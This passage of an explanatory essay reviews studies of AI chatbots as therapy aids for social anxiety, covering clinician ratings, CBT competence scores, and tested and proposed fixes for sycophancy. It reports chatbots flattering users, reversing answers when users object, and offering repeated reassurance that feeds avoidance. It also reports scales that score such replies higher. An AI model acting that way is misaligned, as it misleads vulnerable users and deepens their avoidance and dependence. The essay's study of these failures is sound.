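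The ratings and comments conflict less than they seem to, because clinicians rated quality, helpfulness, empathy, professionalism and fit with the treatment plan, but not whether the reply challenged the patient. A reply could be too soft without scoring lower on empathy. Still, only 30 of the 54 clinicians wrote comments, and people with a complaint are more likely to comment. The sample was also small, with five AI replies from a single model, and Llama 3.1 was among the more consistently concerning chatbots in SIM-VAIL.

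Some tests even give softer replies higher scores. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a simulated teacher who has found a lump and asks for reassurance, though she says it helps for only about twelve minutes. On a scale for holding back from advice, GPT-4.1's comforting reply scored 9.0 and GPT-5's reply scored 4.5. Comfort may well have been right for her, because she had already booked an appointment. But the same scale would also give a higher score to a chatbot that comforted the woman at home on the night of the party.

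A whole session gives a chatbot more chances to challenge someone. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Arthur Herbener and colleagues in which 65 students each had one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. Their problems were mild to moderate, such as anxiety about presentations, and the researchers excluded anyone with a diagnosed disorder. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where the maximum is 66 and 40 is considered competent. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions.

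The chatbot did better than human therapists at general skills such as showing empathy. It did worse at identifying a person's key beliefs and guiding them to question those beliefs, which are the skills that the third reply to the party-goer needs. An older test described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* showed a similar gap in guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that lead patients to their own conclusions. Human therapists received a high score for it from 24% of raters, and ChatGPT-3.5 from only 12%.

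Whether the chatbot's total score was lower than human therapists' depends on which studies are used for comparison. Its adjusted average was 38.1, against 40.3 for therapists in 18 earlier studies. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the study's preprint, reports that the chatbot did worse than therapists overall (d = −0.30), about the same as those in the six best studies (d = −0.08) and better than those in studies of medium quality (d = 0.52). The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and the human scores came from other patients and other raters. Herbener also told Dolan that the scale may need replacing for chatbots, because it wasn't designed to catch a therapist who affirms the client too much.

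### Design changes, tested and proposed

Training can apparently reduce sycophancy. Anthropic collected the ways in which users pressed Claude to agree with them about relationships, and trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial conversations based on them. It then had the new model continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement.

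Extra software around a model may improve its therapy skills. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that a control layer made by the company Limbic raised a model's scores for CBT sessions by 43%. If so, Herbener's results apply to one way of setting up a chatbot, not to chatbots in general. However, higher scores don't establish that clients become less avoidant.

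Weilnhammer and colleagues tested a smaller correction. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Concerning behaviour was about 0.4 points lower on the 10-point scale over the next five turns. They propose software that would detect and rewrite such replies before users see them, but they tested the rewriting only after the fact and with simulated users.

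Letting people choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough to prevent sycophancy, since most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic one. The researchers suggest testing warnings, prompts to reflect and telling users about a chatbot's style, but they expect changes to the models to matter more.

The two changes most relevant to social anxiety are encouraging contact with people and declining repeated reassurance, and both are supported mostly by argument. Zhao and colleagues want designers to consider how assistants affect human connection, but they tested two weeks without AI. Aboujaoude bases his case for more friction on his patients. SIM-VAIL can measure whether chatbots make these changes, since it already scores them higher for pointing users towards other people and gently limiting reassurance. Researchers would need to study real users to learn whether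 people who get such replies phone a friend or close the chat feeling rejected by a listener they had trusted.

A chatbot that challenges people also has to keep them talking. The debating partner at Columbia did this with students who had an assignment to complete, and the exposure chatbots had volunteers who knew the exercises might make them anxious. Someone who opens a chatbot to hear that she can skip a party has no assignment and hasn't volunteered to be made anxious. Weilnhammer and colleagues also warn of the opposite risk, that adding empathy to make a chatbot safer could make people more dependent on it.
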